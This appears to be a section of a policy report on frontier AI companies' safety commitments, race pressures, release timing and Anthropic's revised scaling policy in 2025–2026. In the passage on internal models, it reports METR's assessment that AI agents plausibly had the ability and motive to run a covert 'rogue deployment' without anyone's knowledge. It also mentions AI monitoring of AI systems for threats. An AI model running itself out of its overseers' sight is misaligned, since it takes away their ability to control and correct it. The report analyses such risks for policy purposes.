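The race game with people is the best controlled of these experiments involving human judgement, but it leaves out much of what might restrain a company. The players are anonymous strangers who never meet again, and a setback harms only the person who took the risk. Executives might be more careful than the participants because they worry about customers, employees or lawsuits, or less careful because billions of dollars are at stake, and the experiment doesn't show which pressure is stronger.

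Language models playing companies resemble real developers even less than human participants do. The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the executive each model played, and no one has shown that such a description can capture a real executive's instructions, incentives and doubts. Simulated races between models are more useful for checking whether a game's rules are clear or finding ideas to test on people.

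Intelligence Rising comes closest to the decision real developers face, because its players had to choose whether to deploy a powerful system while others were catching up. Real developers have already shown some restraint of a kind that no team showed at the end of a game. For example, Anthropic has held back the general release of new frontier models while it improves its safeguards. Those models are much weaker than the transformative systems in the exercise, so we can't infer from this what Anthropic would do if the whole race were at stake.

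A company also can't hand a rival the code that will determine its decision. Its managers can change their minds, replace a policy or overrule a safety team, so even a rival with full access would have to guess what the company will do. An embedded evaluator can report a change quickly but can't prove in advance that there won't be one.

Only the program experiment varied how much the players could see, and it did not use human players. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to future race experiments. For instance, an experiment could let half the pairs see each other's moves immediately and the other half only three rounds later. This would test whether people, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, find restraint harder to sustain when a rival can hide its progress.

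## What developers did after promising caution

AI companies have been making public promises since 2023, so outsiders can judge their conduct by standards the companies chose themselves. The people and language models that played the race game made no promises before they started.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to share information about risks, protect their model weights from theft, report publicly on what their models can do, and have both staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

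Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed 76 percent of the time and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

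The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. This doesn't show that the Forum made them more careful, since they are also among the largest developers and all six signed in the first round.

All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The results section gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and nobody scored above two thirds.)

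A company may have kept its promise even where it scored zero, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices private. High scores can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when other conduct contradicted it. None of the 30 indicators measures how long a company tested a model or whether it ever postponed a release, so a company could rush every launch and still score well.

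### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed, including Mistral, had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

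Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the other twelve companies on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have scored higher without inventing new methods. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came third with 24 percent.

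These scores rate companies' written promises, not their conduct. The wording of a promise determines whether anyone can tell that a company has broken it. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as a pause, and left the final decision to their executives. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which may discourage them from making more precise commitments.

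Some companies also later changed the wording of their commitments. In February 2025, Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed them, but anyone who checked Grok 4 against the final text alone wouldn't learn that it had exceeded them.

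Google DeepMind's earlier framework included a threshold for how much AI accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outside estimate that the pace of progress had doubled would have been strong evidence under the old wording that the threshold had been reached, but under the new wording the company could dispute whether a doubling was substantial.

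### The AI Safety Index

Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They considered the companies' policies and their conduct, including safety tests, incident handling and military work. They used evidence up to June 3, so the grades don't cover the Hugging Face break-in or anything the companies have done since September.

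Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. On "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, no company scored above a D+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels.

The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's statement against superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can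 add their own safety controls.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead on all three measures, but their scores are higher on some than on others. Both can show that they did most of what they promised the White House, but neither has a framework that would let an outsider predict when it would stop.

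### Early releases and late system cards

The best evidence of shortened testing comes from press reports about OpenAI. The company said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to finish the safety tests in about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

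GPT-4o was not much more dangerous than GPT-4, so a shorter test was easier to justify. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had been found only after two months. Automation can run the same tests faster, but it may miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

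Companies have also admitted to bringing releases forward. After the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". That December, he declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, and The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the launch of GPT-5.2. These cases show that rivals affect release dates, but not that OpenAI skipped tests, since a company can also release a model sooner by dropping features or moving staff from other projects. OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.2 on the day it came out.

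Outsiders can check more easily whether a system card was late.

| Model | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | About six weeks later |

Google described the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate card. xAI's is the clearest breach because, as Stelling and colleagues note, the company had promised in its draft framework to share test results. A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, but in each case people had to decide whether to use the model before they could read about its risks.

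OpenAI's internal emails from before the Hugging Face break-in are stronger evidence than any of these dates. They are close to a direct record of a company giving up safety work for speed, although they do not show that a particular rival was the reason.

### Releases that companies held back

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests, saying the company could not take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI released the model about three weeks later than planned. On the day he announced the delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open model, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its model.

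Anthropic gave up more when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because it could have sold general access to a model with abilities that no public product had. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, and some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic waited until June to release Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public.

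Within days, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The government later imposed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. Someone who looked only at when customers could use these models might mistake the government's restrictions for the companies' own restraint.

A company that holds back a model from customers can still use it internally. METR studied internal models at four companies and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge. Restricting a model's release protects the public from misuse by customers but does not remove this risk.

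OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months when its competitors had no comparable products, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when it appeared to be ahead in cyberattack capabilities. Both cases fit the view that caution is easier for a company with a comfortable lead. But two cases are too few to test it, and OpenAI also postponed its open-weight model when strong rivals were already on the market.

### Permission to match a careless rival

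Several companies reserve the right to do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI added such a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must first confirm that the risk in the world has really changed.
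- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less when people can get the same help elsewhere. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival released an equally capable model that stopped 60 percent, most attackers would switch to the rival, and OpenAI's extra strictness would mainly inconvenience its honest customers.

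On its own, the requirement to stay ahead of the rival would let OpenAI drop to 61 percent. If a third company with the same clause then copied OpenAI, the least careful company would have lowered the standard for everyone. Much depends on how strictly OpenAI applies its condition about overall risk, which it judges itself. Its promise to announce any adjustment is more useful to rivals, because they would at least know about the change.

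Other companies use different wording with a similar effect. Google DeepMind's third framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so Meta's model can stay below the threshold if a rival's model already enables the same scenario. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 also allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that such provisions make each company's standard depend on the others', though they also cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage.

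### Anthropic's revision

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety framework. Until then, it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, although the May 2025 clause about competitors allowed an exception. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) separates measures the company plans to take regardless of what other developers do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the stricter measures] unilaterally".

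Anthropic's reason is the collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

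An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, mainly involving "highly capable" models. These include AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
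| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to rush is strongest. It clarified in April that it could also pause in situations the appendix doesn't list, but a rival cannot rely on it to do so.

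Conditional promises make some sense, because a company that will be careful whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to hold back. But Anthropic's promise depends on strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, so one secretive company could keep the condition from being met. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. Embedded evaluators at several companies could provide some of that information.

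Critics saw the revision as a retreat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes across the industry a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its own. Anthropic also acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen when it gave up the commitment. In its favour, Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasons at length, whereas some other companies changed their frameworks without clear justification.

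The revision may also make it harder to build trust through promises. Developers can see that the company with the highest-rated framework withdrew its most demanding promise, and they may trust the next one less.

### After Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's revised policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and automation is the likely reason. If effective computing power (a measure that combines more hardware with better algorithms) normally grew ninefold a year, the threshold would be about 81-fold growth in a year.

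According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors in a November 10 stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

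Zinner traced how Anthropic's account had changed. In the first version of the filing, on October 26, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. Three days later, METR published its findings on the company's pace. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, but Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

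Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic's own plan for this stage is to:

- finish ambitious research projects on security
- record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, including from AI systems themselves
- test systematically whether its models behave as intended
- become better than outside participants in its reward schemes at finding jailbreaks
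- publish its progress, subject to outside review

Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop even the best-resourced attackers, but does not firmly commit to doing so itself. The appendix could require a delay, but only if Anthropic had clear evidence that it was ahead or strong evidence that its competitors were careful. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

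Anthropic had already completed part of the plan. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6, almost three months early, the company reached its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants. It had compared an automated system with the results of its programs that reward people for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by November 12. A week later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, but the July version of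 the policy was still in force.

The largest changes came on November 30, when Amodei announced the postponed training run, the 14-day wait and the pause in general releases. He called these steps experiments, and the policy's published plan for this threshold required none of them. Anthropic therefore did more than it had promised, and it can end these steps without breaking its promise.

### Twelve weeks since September 12

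By December 5, 12 weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, developers had put out new releases but had also shown signs of restraint.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September | OpenAI delays training its most powerful models after a security failure |
| October 6 | Anthropic completes its goal for finding jailbreaks |
| November 9 | Date of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
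| November 16 | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |
| By November 19 | Tencent releases the weights of its Hy4 flash model |
| November 30 | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models |

Other American developers kept releasing models. Later in November, OpenAI published data on how the perplexity of its models had changed over time, and Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure. Competitors could use such data to judge how fast OpenAI is progressing, which they would need to know under any agreement on common ceilings.

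Delay for safety has changed the most visibly of the four signs of rushed deployment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. But the pause began only three weeks after the date on the Mythos 5.2 system card. If Anthropic would normally have waited two months before its next major release, customers would not notice any delay until January.

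Anthropic's safeguards improved, but the improvement is hard to credit to the September statements. In February, the company had already set its goal for finding jailbreaks, and the reward schemes it used for comparison ended on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay. It is even harder to tell whether testing time changed after September, because the law does not require developers to publish how many days testers had with each model.

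Release dates are public, but 12 weeks is too short to learn much from them. Suppose three developers each release a major model every six weeks on average. Together they would normally release six models in 12 weeks, or about three if they halved their pace. But if release dates were random and independent, they would release three or fewer about 15 percent of the time without slowing down. Over a full year at their normal pace, they would release 26 on average, and the chance of 13 or fewer would be below 1 percent. Real release dates are not random or independent, because companies plan them and respond to each other, so even a year of data would have to be interpreted carefully.

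There is also no good comparison group. The heads of all four leading American developers endorsed a slower pace within days, so we can't use any of their companies to see what would have happened without the endorsements. Tencent and Mistral did not take part, but they are not at the frontier and have different customers, laws and chip supplies. If they released models more often than the leaders this autumn, that could have many causes.

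A slower release schedule could hide faster internal progress. A company that stops selling new models can give the computing power it saves to its researchers, who may then use an unreleased model to build the next one. To measure this, an evaluator would need records of when staff first used each model and what they used it for.

Companies were under several other pressures in the same weeks. The Hugging Face break-in had exposed weak security before anyone endorsed a slower pace, and OpenAI delayed its training after another failure of its own. Governments were watching more closely, and the White House Accord, signed on September 29, committed six companies to new controls. AI share prices fell in November, which can make investors less willing to fund a race. Any of these might have led a company to hold back without a promise from its rivals. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview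 in April, five months before the endorsements, so it might well have held back a dangerous model this autumn without them.
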